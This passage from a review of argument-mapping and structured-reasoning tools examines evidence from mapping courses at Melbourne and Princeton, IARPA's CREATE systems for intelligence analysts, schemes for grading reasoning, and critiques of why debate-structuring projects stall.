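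*Guided Sensemaking* describes a design that has yet to be tested, but Bhatia and colleagues cite encouraging results from related systems. In one study, people who brainstormed with AI agents that used IBIS each had more ideas and felt less hesitant to contribute than people in human-only groups. Users of the Italian forum also had more ideas, but the extra ideas had fewer arguments attached.

Any test would need to closely examine the Curator, which replaces the Deliberatorium's moderators. It merges claims that nearly repeat each other and keeps links to the original posts. A good model should match "Shops will earn more once the cars are gone" with the claim about takings, which a comparison of wording could easily miss. But the Curator might also merge "Visits held up during the trial" with "Takings held up during the trial". The shopkeeper's reply that people came to look at the Christmas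 lights and bought nothing would then appear to answer the claim about visits, which it doesn't contradict. Users can look up where the Curator has put their contributions, so the shopkeeper could notice the mistake if he checked.

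## Effects of argument-mapping courses on students

Kialo Edu bases its case for mapping in schools on studies of courses. In these studies, the students who draw the maps usually take one reasoning test before the course and another after it. The tests normally contain no maps, so a higher score after the course suggests that students have learned something they can use without the software.

### The Melbourne course

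Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, tested students taking a first-year critical-thinking course at the University of Melbourne in 2002 and 2003. They based their approach on research on top performers in fields such as music and sport, which found that skill comes from long hours spent repeating graded exercises until they are mastered, with feedback from a coach. A university can't afford a coach for each of 150 students, so van Gelder and colleagues built Reason!Able, the forerunner of Rationale, to do part of the coach's job. It made students place each claim on a map, which helped tutors see where the reasoning had gone wrong.

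In one of the easiest exercises, students had to map and then evaluate an internet post's argument that the United States hadn't declared war on al-Qaeda, because war is something one state declares on another and al-Qaeda isn't a state.

The course lasted 12 weeks. Of the 292 students who enrolled over the two years, 232 took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions, at both the start and the end. Their average score rose from 18.82 to 22.40. To compare gains on different tests, researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. The test's manual gives a standard deviation of 4.46 for American college students, so the effect size is

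(22.40 − 18.82) / 4.46 = 0.80

A gain that large would take a student from the middle of the group to the 79th percentile.

The study had no control group, so some of the gain may not have come from the course. Van Gelder and colleagues estimated from earlier research that the students would have gained about 0.3 in a semester anyway, which leaves 0.5 for the course. That estimate is shaky because one of its sources dates from 1963 and another followed students who were already taking a course in writing and critical thinking. Also, if the 60 students who missed a test were the ones who had stopped doing the work, the average for the rest makes the course look more effective than it was.

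The software also recorded how long each student practised. The 124 students with usable records averaged ten hours over the semester, and those who practised more tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.31 (a perfect relationship would be 1). A straight line fitted to these figures gives about one extra correct answer for every six hours of practice, and a gain of nearly two questions for a student with no recorded practice. That is half the average gain, and would have to come from the lectures and tutorials, ordinary progress at university, or having taken a similar test before. These estimates are rough, because errors in the records would make practice look less important than it was, and keen students may both practise more and improve more for other reasons.

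### Comparing one course with another

Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses, many of them unpublished, and gave the larger studies more weight. The average effect size was about 0.7, and 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. He compared these figures with averages from other researchers' meta-analyses, which were about 0.11 for an ordinary semester at university and 0.34 for critical-thinking teaching in general. On these numbers, mapping courses had about twice the effect of other critical-thinking courses.

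Van Gelder acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. He writes that the ideal is a large trial in which researchers randomly assign students to two courses that are alike except that one uses mapping, then give everyone the same test. Nobody had run such a trial. Universities find it hard to set up two versions of a subject and assign students to them at random, and it is also hard to keep the versions alike in everything except the maps.

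Random assignment makes the two groups similar in ability and motivation, apart from chance differences. Van Gelder's comparison involves different students at different universities taking different tests. Effect sizes can also mislead because they depend on how spread out the scores are. A class that improves by 3.58 questions has an effect size of 0.80 if the standard deviation is 4.46. At a selective university, where scores are closer together, the standard deviation might be 3, and the same improvement would be an effect size of 1.19.

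A study's design also affects the size of its result. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, whose earlier work supplied van Gelder's 0.34. The average effect of critical-thinking teaching was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after, 0.33 in studies that compared groups without random assignment, and 0.30 in true experiments. All 26 of van Gelder's studies are of the before-and-after type. If their effect of 0.7 shrank in the same proportion as the drop from 0.39 to 0.30, it would be 0.54, which is still substantial.

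Van Gelder's 0.7 includes whatever students would have gained anyway, while studies with a control group exclude it. A fairer comparison would subtract that gain first. Subtracting 0.11 leaves about 0.6, well above the 0.34 for critical-thinking teaching in general. Subtracting 0.3, the figure van Gelder and colleagues used in 2004, leaves 0.4, barely above 0.34. This comparison is slightly unfair to mapping, because the 0.34 probably averages studies with and without control groups. But mapping's advantage over ordinary teaching could be large or small, depending on how much students would have gained anyway, which nobody measured in the mapping courses.

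The higher average for intensive courses is also hard to interpret. Van Gelder counted a course as highly intensive if mapping was the main activity, students had a lot of homework and instructors were very good at mapping. Any of these could explain why the students gained more.

### The Princeton seminar

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to a fair test. It compared 105 first-year students at Princeton University who took a mapping seminar with 56 first-years who didn't. The seminar ran between 2013 and 2017, in seven classes of 15.

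For 12 weeks, students in the seminar worked in twos and threes to map passages from published philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors went round the room helping. The students also spent about five and a half hours a week on further maps. They showed the instructors their drafts, revised them, and received detailed written comments on the finished versions. The instructors rarely explained the readings because they wanted students to work out the arguments themselves. They withheld grades during the semester so that students would concentrate on the comments.

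Both groups took Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and control students about 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71. They liken the seminar students' improvement to the gap in median scores between an American law school ranked in the top 10 and one in the top 30.

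Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students at random, because Princeton admits students to these seminars by application. They recruited controls mainly from people who had shown interest in the seminar but hadn't got a place. This made the two groups more alike in keenness, and the groups also planned to study similar subjects. But the control students started slightly ahead, with an average of 17.4 correct answers against 15.9 for the seminar students. Students with low first scores tended to gain more than students with high ones, as one would expect if some low scores were due to bad luck. Allowing for this reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.3.

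The 0.71 is also on a different scale from the Melbourne figure of 0.80. It is the seminar's advantage divided by the standard deviation of students' gains, which was about 2.9 questions. Van Gelder and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of scores, which vary more than gains. At Princeton, the standard deviation of scores on the first test was 4.1 questions, so the seminar's advantage is about 0.5 on the Melbourne scale, or 0.4 after adjusting for starting scores. That is still a worthwhile gain from one course, on a test whose questions look quite different from the seminar's exercises.

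Cullen and colleagues also made a smaller comparison, of essays by one class of 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large introductory philosophy course. Both groups read the same texts and wrote on the same topics. A grader who didn't know who had written the essays or what the study was about scored each one for structure, accuracy and understanding on nine-point scales. The seminar students averaged 1.4 points higher on structure and on accuracy, and 1.7 points higher on understanding, for an overall effect size of 0.87. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, because there were so few seminar essays. The study also had no essays from before the course, so the seminar students may already have been better at writing about philosophy.

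### Problems with the tests

Cullen and colleagues chose the LSAT partly because they distrust the California test. They cite research showing that its questions do not measure a single skill very consistently, that its two forms are not equivalent, and that the forms share some questions, word for word or with trivial changes. At Melbourne, about half the students took each form first, which largely cancels out any difference in difficulty. This doesn't correct for the shared questions, because every student saw them twice.

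In earlier studies by Thomason and colleagues, students who took both tests showed effects on the LSAT that were about a third the size of those on the California test. If that ratio held for the Melbourne course, its gain of 0.80 would be equivalent to about 0.27 on the LSAT, before subtracting any ordinary progress. Cullen and colleagues write that the precise reason for the gap is unknown. The California test may exaggerate gains, or the LSAT may not measure some of what students learn. The larger LSAT gain at Princeton suggests that the teaching also matters, since the seminar used real academic texts and gave students a lot of feedback.

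Other tests of critical thinking have problems too. Liu (2014), in *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, found no clear definition of what such tests are supposed to measure. Baker University in Kansas used an essay test from 1990 to 1996 and then switched to the California test. According to *The Institutional Assessment of Critical Thinking*, both gave positive results, but the results differed. Essay test results also depend on who marks them. Possin (2013), in *A Serious Flaw in the Collegiate Learning Assessment [CLA] Test*, argues that this popular essay test may be well designed but that its scorers make it invalid.

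Some researchers instead use the maps that students produce as the outcome measure. *Charting the field* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, nine of which did this. Students who have just learned to draw maps should draw better ones, so better maps are weak evidence that students reason better without maps.

### Whether the diagrams matter

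Students on these courses did hard exercises and received detailed comments as well as learning to draw maps. Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, describes the method as lots of practice plus mapping software. Rider and Thomason (2008), in *Cognitive and Pedagogical Benefits of Argument Mapping*, call it LAMP ("Lots of Argument Mapping Practice"). Perhaps a course with equally hard exercises and detailed comments would work just as well if students wrote in prose.

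Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the Princeton study cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of an intensive, interactive course focused on arguments, because its control students had no intensive training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams. They describe laboratory experiments, then under way, that could separate the two. Beginners would learn to analyse arguments from either diagrams or prose examples, then answer questions about the structure of short texts. One group would see a diagram of each argument and the other a matching description in words. If the drawing itself helps, the first group should do better.

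Diagrams might help by making feedback easier to give. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy (2003) describes teaching with the Melbourne method and finding that maps often showed precisely how students were going wrong, for example when they mistook a co-premise for a separate reason. A tutor can see this mistake at a glance on a map, whereas an essay may leave it unclear whether the student meant the two claims to work together.

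If maps work by improving feedback, somebody still has to give it. Van Gelder writes that too few teachers have strong mapping skills, which he sees as a key obstacle to wider use. He hopes automated feedback, like the Monash program's ticks and crosses, will help.

Students can also improve through practice without diagrams. Ricco (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning*, reviews research on school pupils and includes training studies only if they had a control group. In some of the programmes, pupils spend long periods arguing with each other and then reflect on how the arguments went. Their essays afterwards give more space to opposing views, use more counterarguments and defend the writer's position better. Ricco attributes this to opponents repeatedly asking for reasons, which teaches pupils to ask themselves for reasons when they write.

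Lafuente and Alvarez (2016) tested the diagrams more directly by giving all students the same task and varying only the format. The students debated in an online forum and then analysed their own debates together. The control group used text-based tools and the others used Debategraph. The results depended on whether the students or the instructor did the assessing, so neither format was clearly better.

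Dwyer's *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* compared argument maps with traditional methods on recall, comprehension and critical thinking. Chang and colleagues report that in Dwyer's published experiments, students who built either argument maps or hierarchical outlines remembered more than students who only summarised a text. Because an outline is indented text with no boxes or arrows, this suggests that the benefit came from sorting out which claims belonged under which, at least for memory, which is a different skill from judging an argument.

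It is also unclear how much more students learn with software than with pencil and paper. Van Gelder and colleagues argue that drawing anything beyond a simple map by hand is slow and laborious, so software leaves students more time for the reasoning. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that students learn more from a map on a screen than from the same map on paper. A fair test would give a software group and a paper group the same number of exercises and the same comments. Chang and colleagues found few studies that compared one program with another. Rationale appeared in 10 of the 45 studies, more than any other tool, but they think these differences in use probably have more to do with access and familiarity than with how well students learn.

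### Evidence since 2015

The randomised trial that van Gelder wanted is hard to find in the later literature. Chang and colleagues, who searched for studies in February 2024, reviewed 45 and classified 34 as quasi-experiments, meaning studies without full random assignment. They classified the other 11 as qualitative, mixed-methods or case studies, or as having no stated design. Only 13 of the 45 had more than 100 participants, and 26 had fewer than 50. Chang and colleagues call for large randomised trials, as van Gelder in effect had nine years before their search.

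Some recent studies have weaker designs than Princeton's. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli tested one group of Italian students three times over a four-day course. The students improved, but without a control group it is impossible to know how much of the improvement came from mapping and how much from repeating the tests.

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 14 studies in higher education. FDU (2026), the university where one author teaches, announced that argument visualisation tools significantly improved critical thinking and academic writing, most of all for multilingual students and those learning English as a foreign language. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't help decide between the large and small estimates of what mapping adds. And if the 14 studies resemble the 45 that Chang and colleagues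 reviewed, most had no random assignment. Pooling such studies reduces chance error but leaves any bias they share.

Lin and colleagues also found that students gained most when teachers combined the tools with focused, step-by-step instruction, and less when teachers used the tools throughout a course. This seems at odds with van Gelder's finding that the most intensive courses produced the largest gains. The studies may have measured different things. A short unit might end with a task close to what it taught, such as planning an essay, while a semester-long course might end with a general reasoning test. Another possibility is that step-by-step teaching is what matters, and a semester of mapping helps only when it includes enough of that teaching.

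### The student and the councillor

Months of practice with feedback can improve a person's reasoning. The Princeton study is the best evidence for this, because its students outscored a control group on a well-established test, even after adjustment for starting scores. A planner who had taken the seminar would probably write a better memo about the high street, whether or not the diagrams were the reason.

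Her map might still not help a councillor decide whether the case for closure is sound. Ricco notes that pupils who can justify claims in their own essays can't always identify the main claim and the evidence in a text. The Princeton instructors did use maps to find students' mistakes, but these were often misreadings of passages the instructors already knew, and the instructors often supplied a model map to show what the student had missed. The councillor has no model map of the planner's argument, and the memo may be the first she has heard of the trial closure.

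The laboratory experiments that Cullen and colleagues described are closer to her situation, since the participants look at diagrams somebody else drew. But the questions are about how each argument fits together, so a reader could answer them all correctly without finding out whether the premises are true.

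## Trials with intelligence analysts and the grading of reasoning

Like the councillor with the planner's memo, an official who reads an intelligence report has to act on an argument about facts she can't easily check, written by someone who knows the material better than she does. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the American government had good reason to ask which methods make such reports more reliable.

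US intelligence agencies widely recommend structured analytic techniques, which are prescribed procedures for weighing evidence and hypotheses, but there was little evidence that they worked. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman cite a review of 12 core techniques in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. Coulthart, who conducted the review, found that researchers had studied only six of the techniques, and only three in credible research. One of those three had consistently worked.

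### Four systems for reasoning in groups

In January 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, launched a programme called CREATE. The name stands for Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation. IARPA paid four university teams to build software that combined structured techniques with group work, and planned to test the results over four and a half years. Boicu, Marcu and colleagues (2018), in *Co-Arg*, describe the four systems and how IARPA's testers meant to use them:

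| System | University | What users produce | Planned team size | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Arg | George Mason | Diagrams linking evidence to hypotheses | Up to 12 | A couple of hours |
| BARD | Monash | Bayesian networks | 12 | A couple of hours |
| TRACE | Syracuse | Analyses supported by various techniques | 1 | Minimal |
| SWARM | Melbourne | Written reports that the group discusses and rates | 24 | Minimal |

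Co-Arg is the closest of the four to an argument map, and its diagrams descend from Wigmore's charts of trial evidence. In one training example, the user assesses whether an apocalyptic sect has chemical weapons. The sect would need expertise, materials and funds to have developed them. A source with a good record says that one member has a chemistry degree. The user rates the source's report as "very likely" to be true (80–95% on Co-Arg's scale). She rates the step from a degree to weapons expertise as only "likely" (55–70%), because a chemistry graduate may never have learned to make weapons. The program takes the lower of the two ratings, so it is "likely" that the sect has the expertise.

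Co-Arg uses the same rule when a conclusion needs all of its premises together, so if expertise, materials and funds are each "likely", the conclusion is too. Under ordinary probability theory, if the three were independent and each had a probability of 65%, the chance that the sect had all of them would be 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 27%. Boicu and colleagues deliberately took their rule from a different theory of probability, which they consider intuitive and easy to use. But an official who reads "likely" in the report and looks up its meaning will find 55–70%.

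### The comparison that lost its volunteers

IARPA asked two outside groups, the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, to compare the systems. They added two control systems built on Google Docs, one for individuals and one for teams. Volunteers would receive a problem and choose one of the six systems to solve it with. IARPA's first target was an effect size of 0.25, rising to 1.0 by the programme's third phase.

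Korb and colleagues, who built BARD, report that the volunteers received no significant payment and that so many dropped out, whichever system they used, that the testers stopped early with no statistically useful data. The share who left during training was roughly proportional to how long the training took. This favoured TRACE and SWARM, which needed little training, over the two systems that required people to learn a new way of representing arguments.

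Even a completed test would have been hard to interpret, because the volunteers chose their own systems. Someone willing to spend two hours learning about Bayesian networks may already be better at probability than someone who opens a Google document. According to IARPA, CREATE ended in February 2020, about three years into a planned four and a half years. The evidence on how well the systems worked therefore comes mainly from the teams that built them.

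### BARD teams against individuals

Korb and colleagues expected the official test to fail and ran a smaller one with paid participants. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and another 58 to work alone with Google's ordinary office tools. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems with known correct answers. One involved explaining away, as in the case of the busy shops and Christmas, and another involved evidence that isn't independent, like the newspaper article that repeated the council's figure.

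BARD's procedure borrows from the Delphi method, in which group members work anonymously and revise their answers after seeing other people's. Each member first built her own network, and could see and discuss the others' networks only after publishing hers to the team. One participant, acting as facilitator, then chose the best report or combined several.

Markers who had a list of correct answers and relevant observations gave a point for each one they found. The effect sizes below use the standard deviation of the individuals' scores.

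| Problem | Individuals' average points | BARD teams' average points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Kernel error (explaining away) | 6.9 | 18.3 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack (dependent evidence) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 |

These are very large effects. The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the individuals learned pen-and-paper methods that could in principle solve all three problems exactly. The markers could often guess which reports came from BARD, so Korb and colleagues disguised some reports as coming from the other group. The disguise had no detectable effect on the marks.

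But the BARD users also had teammates, and a team can beat an individual without special software by submitting its best member's work. If five people each write a report alone with Google's tools and scores follow a bell curve, the best of the five reports will on average score nearly 1.2 standard deviations above a typical individual's. BARD's teams averaged about five active members, so picking the best report could account for most of the effect on the cyberattack problem and about half of the effect on the kernel problem. These are upper limits for picking alone, because they assume that teams always recognise their best report.

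For 23 of BARD's 114 team reports, the facilitator submitted nothing, so the software selected a report. It chose the one with the highest ratings or, if too few members had rated any, the longest.

Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams with Google Docs could have outperformed BARD teams on these problems, but they did not test any. The best evidence that the tool itself helps is the earlier experiment by Cruz and colleagues, in which people working alone did better with a version of BARD than with Microsoft Word, with an effect size of 0.8. The lone BARD users earned 48% of the available points on a similar set of problems, compared with 41% for the BARD teams in the later trial. This difference doesn't show that working in teams lowered scores, because Cruz and colleagues tested people in a laboratory and paid bonuses for good answers, while about half of the participants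 in each group of the later trial had dropped out by the final week, even though they were paid.

The problems also suited the tool because they included every probability, but nobody has told the councillor how likely visits are to hold up before Christmas.

### Less structure, similar gains

TRACE's designers doubted that analysts benefit from following fixed steps. One well-known technique of this kind is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst lists all the hypotheses and evidence, marks in a table which evidence is inconsistent with which hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For the high street, the hypotheses might be that shoppers tolerate closure and that Christmas kept the shops full. Busy shops are consistent with both, so the table would show that the trial result is little help in choosing between them. Several countries' intelligence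 agencies promote the technique, but Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that it has had little empirical testing.

*Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared three conditions in one web application: no technique, a typical technique with steps in a set order, and TRACE, which supports analysis without imposing an order. TRACE users produced the best reasoning. Because the trial included a second technique, this result is harder to attribute to simply having some kind of help. That technique wasn't argument mapping, so the trial doesn't show that flexible support works better than mapping.

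The blog Eight to Late (2020) names SWARM's leaders as Richard de Rozario and Tim van Gelder, who helped to develop the argument-mapping software Rationale. SWARM, however, does not require anyone to draw a map. Each member drafts a report in prose, and the others comment on it, edit it and rate it from 0 to 100. The top-rated draft becomes the template for the group's final version. Van Gelder told GCN (2017), an American news site about government technology, that the main aim was a well-reasoned analysis instead of consensus, and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement".

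The SWARM team tested the platform on its intended users. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports that the analysts wrote using their organisations' normal tools and methods. The effect size was 1.37 in SWARM's favour. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of the ordinary ones.

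This is the most realistic of the three trials, since the participants did this kind of work for a living. Like the BARD trial, it doesn't show which component mattered, because the platform introduced both crowdsourcing and a new technique. The gain may have come from colleagues reading each other's drafts, which an office could arrange with a shared document. SWARM's effect of 1.37 is close to BARD's smallest effect of 1.4. This suggests that a large measured gain is possible without diagrams, although the systems can't be ranked against each other because the two trials used different people, problems and controls.

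In April 2020, soon after CREATE ended, about 100 researchers from Australia's eight leading universities spent three weeks using SWARM to analyse how the country might relax its COVID-19 restrictions. IARPA reports that their "Roadmap to Recovery" went to the health minister and the chief medical officer. This shows that a large group of experts could use the platform under pressure, but it is unknown whether they produced better advice than they would have by email.

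### Marking reasoning against official standards

The SWARM trial measured how well-reasoned the reports were, so its result depends on whether graders can recognise good reasoning. BARD's markers had a list of correct answers, but agencies have no such list for an ordinary intelligence report and have to grade it on its reasoning alone.

American intelligence agencies use Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets out nine standards of "analytic tradecraft". These include describing how credible sources are, explaining uncertainties, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives, and arguing clearly and logically. Staff at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, grade reports with a rating scale built on these standards. The online forum post *help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* calls the scale the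 industry standard in American intelligence.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether different people using the scale reach the same verdict. They simplified it to eight criteria, each worth up to three points, and gave it to 41 postgraduate students. Three students independently graded each of 27 reports that SWARM's testers had written about problems with known solutions. Consistency was poor, at 0.29 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. Two students grading the same report differed by an average of 5.4 points out of 24. The students' grades also correlated only weakly (0.29) with ratings by members of the SWARM team, who knew the problems well.

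In a second experiment, 36 other students first practiced in groups of two or three, spending 45 minutes agreeing on grades for a sample report. Each then graded a new report alone. Consistency and the correlation with the SWARM team's ratings both rose to 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues call this cautiously encouraging, since the government's own evaluators have more training and discuss their grades with each other.

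The second experiment covered only 13 reports, and the consistency figure comes from the 10 that had three graders. Its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. Students who had practised together graded the same report, so part of their agreement may reflect a convention their group had settled on that morning. A lenient group and a strict group would each look consistent, even if they would have given the same report very different grades. Such conventions wouldn't explain the closer match with the SWARM team's ratings, but a correlation based on 13 reports could easily be far from the true value.

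With practice, the students agreed more about whether a report explained its uncertainties, considered alternatives and used suitable graphics. Practice helped least with the criteria that matter most to a checker, and the students still disagreed substantially about the report's description of sources, the accuracy of its judgments and the logic of its argument. Marcoci and colleagues found that practice made almost no difference to the reliability of a single grader, and they advise against having one analyst assess a report alone.

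A high grade also does not mean that the conclusion is right. One criterion is whether the report "makes accurate judgments", but the boxes on the students' scoring sheet were "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". A report that stated a wrong answer without qualification could apparently get full marks for accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues left open whether reports that satisfy ICD 203 make better predictions. They quoted Tetlock and Mellers, who wrote that the agencies had placed a "massive institutional bet" that such reports do.

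### Choosing the better of two arguments

Grading might be easier if people only had to say which of two arguments is better. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested this with 279 short arguments from the SWARM project. Teams of 5 to 21 people had written the arguments to justify their answers to 17 problems, which included logic puzzles, business-school admission questions and identifying where photographs were taken. Because the problems had normative solutions, Marcoci and colleagues could check whether people preferred the argument for the more accurate answer.

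The first raters were 218 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. They read a problem, saw two teams' arguments side by side and clicked on the better-justified one. When one team's answer was more accurate, they chose that team's argument 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six experts, who had studied logic or the psychology of reasoning at postgraduate level and taught logic, chose it 74% of the time on nine of the problems. Part of that gap comes from the choice of problems, since on arguments that both groups judged, the experts scored 76% and the online raters 66%.

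*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022) had earlier analysed the same choices by comparing the majority's choice with the answer closest to the correct one. This gave an accuracy of 68% for novices and 78% for experts. Asking several people may therefore help a little, though the two analyses also counted accuracy differently.

The averages hide big differences between problems:

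| Problem | Teams' average share correct | Novices prefer the more accurate answer | Experts prefer the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critical reasoning, first problem | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Critical reasoning, second problem | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Identifying a document | 17% | 74% | Not tested |
| Simple probability | 7% | 52% | 44% |

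The probability problem is the most troubling, because experts did slightly worse on it than they would have by flipping a coin. In the problem, a game-show contestant meets a stranger from one of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. The stranger doesn't have one, and the task is to work out how likely he is to belong to group A.

One team counted the people without licences, 80 in group A and 40 in group B, and correctly answered 80 out of 120, or 67%. Another team wrote out Bayes' theorem, defined its symbols, put in the percentages and got 25%, which is the right answer for someone with a licence, not someone without one. A reader who sees the theorem but doesn't check which people it was applied to could easily think the second team had reasoned more carefully.

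Marcoci and colleagues suggest that correct answers to this problem were so rare that the experts had little to go on. That may be part of the explanation, since most comparisons must have been between a wrong answer and a less wrong one. But few teams identified the document correctly either, and novices still usually picked the better answers there. Readers can look at the source of a text once someone has found it, but they can check a probability only by working it out again.

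The raters may also have been responding to effort. Novices preferred the work of a 21-person team to that of a 5-person team 82% of the time, and experts did so 85% of the time. This preference was partly justified, because larger teams tended to give more accurate answers, but they also wrote more. Across the nine shared problems, an argument's length predicted the accuracy of its answer almost as well as novices' preferences did. The correlation with accuracy was 0.27 for length, 0.34 for how often novices chose the argument, and 0.41 for how often experts chose it.

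Each choice is quick, typically taking novices 9 seconds and experts 14 after the first reading. But ranking a large set takes many choices, because 100 arguments make 4,950 pairs. Marcoci and colleagues cut this to about 2,000 by assuming that if one argument beats a second, it also beats every argument the second has beaten. With three novices judging each remaining pair, the ranking stayed close to the full one.

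They also tried to replace the raters with a statistical model that used 121 features of the wording, such as length and how often words like "however" appeared. When the model had seen other arguments about the same problem, it predicted the raters' preferences fairly well. On new problems, it struggled to do better than a word count at picking out accurate answers. The model had learned what good answers to particular problems looked like, which is no help with a memo on a new subject. (Current language models can read an argument for its content, so this failure says little about them.)

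Forced choice takes few resources, and the raters had no stake in the result. But experts chose wrongly about a quarter of the time, on problems far simpler than whether to close a street. The method also produces only a ranking, so the councillor could learn that the planner's memo is better argued than the shopkeeper's and still not know whether to believe it. A BARD team choosing which report to submit faces a similar difficulty, which means few teams can have got the full benefit of having five reports to choose from.

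### Automatic comments on a draft

According to HSToday, a homeland-security news site, IARPA's REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis, and Sourcing Online) asked for software that would comment automatically on an analyst's draft, much as a word processor flags spelling and grammar. IARPA argues that many structured techniques take so much extra time that analysts don't widely use them. With REASON, analysts would write as usual and take up whichever comments seemed useful.

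Each team had to build software with three components. The first finds relevant evidence that the draft leaves out, including evidence against its conclusion. The second identifies strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning, and the third turns the results into comments that help the analyst improve the report. Given the planner's memo, the first component might find a calendar showing that the trial closure ran in December. The second might identify the memo's unstated premise about takings.

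Looking for missing evidence goes beyond the argument maps and marking schemes described so far, which work only with what the author supplies. It also gives the reader something definite to check, such as whether the calendar shows December. Comments on reasoning are harder to test because there is no equivalent of a spelling checker's dictionary. Somebody has to decide whether a comment about logic is right, and Marcoci and colleagues' students disagreed about logic even after practising together. IARPA planned to have independent testers assess the software, and those testers would need a better standard than the students had.

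The comments also go to the report's author. A planner determined to close the high street could read the comment about December, delete it and send the memo to the councillor unchanged.

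## Why most tools and sites stalled

Scott Alexander knows of projects that try to structure debate because their founders ask him for grants. He always refuses, and in May 2026 he explained why in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Joyce, who runs the Society Library and has spent most of a decade building and studying such projects, conceded in her reply that the critics are right about most of the roughly 168 she counts.

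A tool can fail by attracting hardly anyone, or by attracting plenty of people but leaving them unable to tell a sound argument from a bad one. Alexander offers reasons for both failures, and a good explanation of one may do little to explain the other.

### Disputes about weight

The claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy is true of some lockdowns and some economic measures, but it doesn't show that lockdowns were bad. Somebody who wants to show that has to work out how large the economic harm was, what other harm the lockdowns did, how much good they did, and how to weigh the harm against the good. A person who objects on civil rights grounds may not care how that comparison comes out.

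Alexander once sat on a panel about why people disagree over the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people give great weight to a theoretical argument that AI will improve explosively, while others distrust theoretical arguments and expect slow change. Every box on a map of that dispute could be accurate. Alexander thinks disputes like this seldom come from the factual errors or named fallacies that people who map arguments usually hope to find.

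Joyce replies that a proper map would contain everything Alexander lists. Each question about size would become a box with its own evidence, objections and further questions, and the boxes could hold probabilities as well as words. She says Alexander's five-circle diagram is far less detailed than a real debate map.

Joyce is right that a map can hold quantities. Suppose that closing the high street would bring the town an extra £200,000 a year in takings, but add four minutes to 3,000 bus journeys a day on 300 days a year. The delays would total 60,000 hours a year. If those are the only effects, closure is worthwhile only if an hour's delay is valued at less than £3.33. A nested map could show all of this, and a councillor could see exactly where the planner and a bus passenger disagree, but she would still have to decide what an hour is worth. Joyce accepts that disagreement is often about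 frames more than facts, and that no map will persuade someone who doesn't want to change their mind.

Some disagreements have even less to do with the points on a map. KMWorld's *The great debates*, a column about Debategraph, describes a couple arguing about Boston taxi drivers who objected to buying electronic toll passes. The wife said that paying at the end of the month could put drivers in debt. The husband said that setting the money aside took only a little discipline. Both points would fit on Debategraph, and both were new to the columnist. But the columnist thought that the couple's underlying disagreement was about whether the world is basically fair, and that arguments about tolls were unlikely to change either person's mind.

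This helps explain why argument maps so rarely settle disputes, but it doesn't explain well why so few people draw them. People argue about lockdowns and fairness all the time in places that offer no better way to settle those disputes.

### Who argues and who needs to know

Alexander's other main objection is that too few people would want to use such a tool. An app for arguing, like a dating app, is useless until it has enough members for each to find a match, and he thinks accuracy attracts people less than sex does. He also suspects that people online want to attack the other side rather than argue, though an attack sometimes leads to an argument. He says this is true of him too, since he likes writing posts about why he is right and answers critics out of obligation. He might use a more laborious format if it persuaded people more efficiently, but he thinks mapping is an inefficient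 way to persuade people.

Joyce answers that the people arguing were never the customers. She compares argument maps to a trial record, which the two lawyers don't need but the jury, the appeal court and later students do. Her examples of users include a mediator helping cities with ballot decisions, a senator, a think tank, and OpenAI's policy team, which asked the Society Library for maps.

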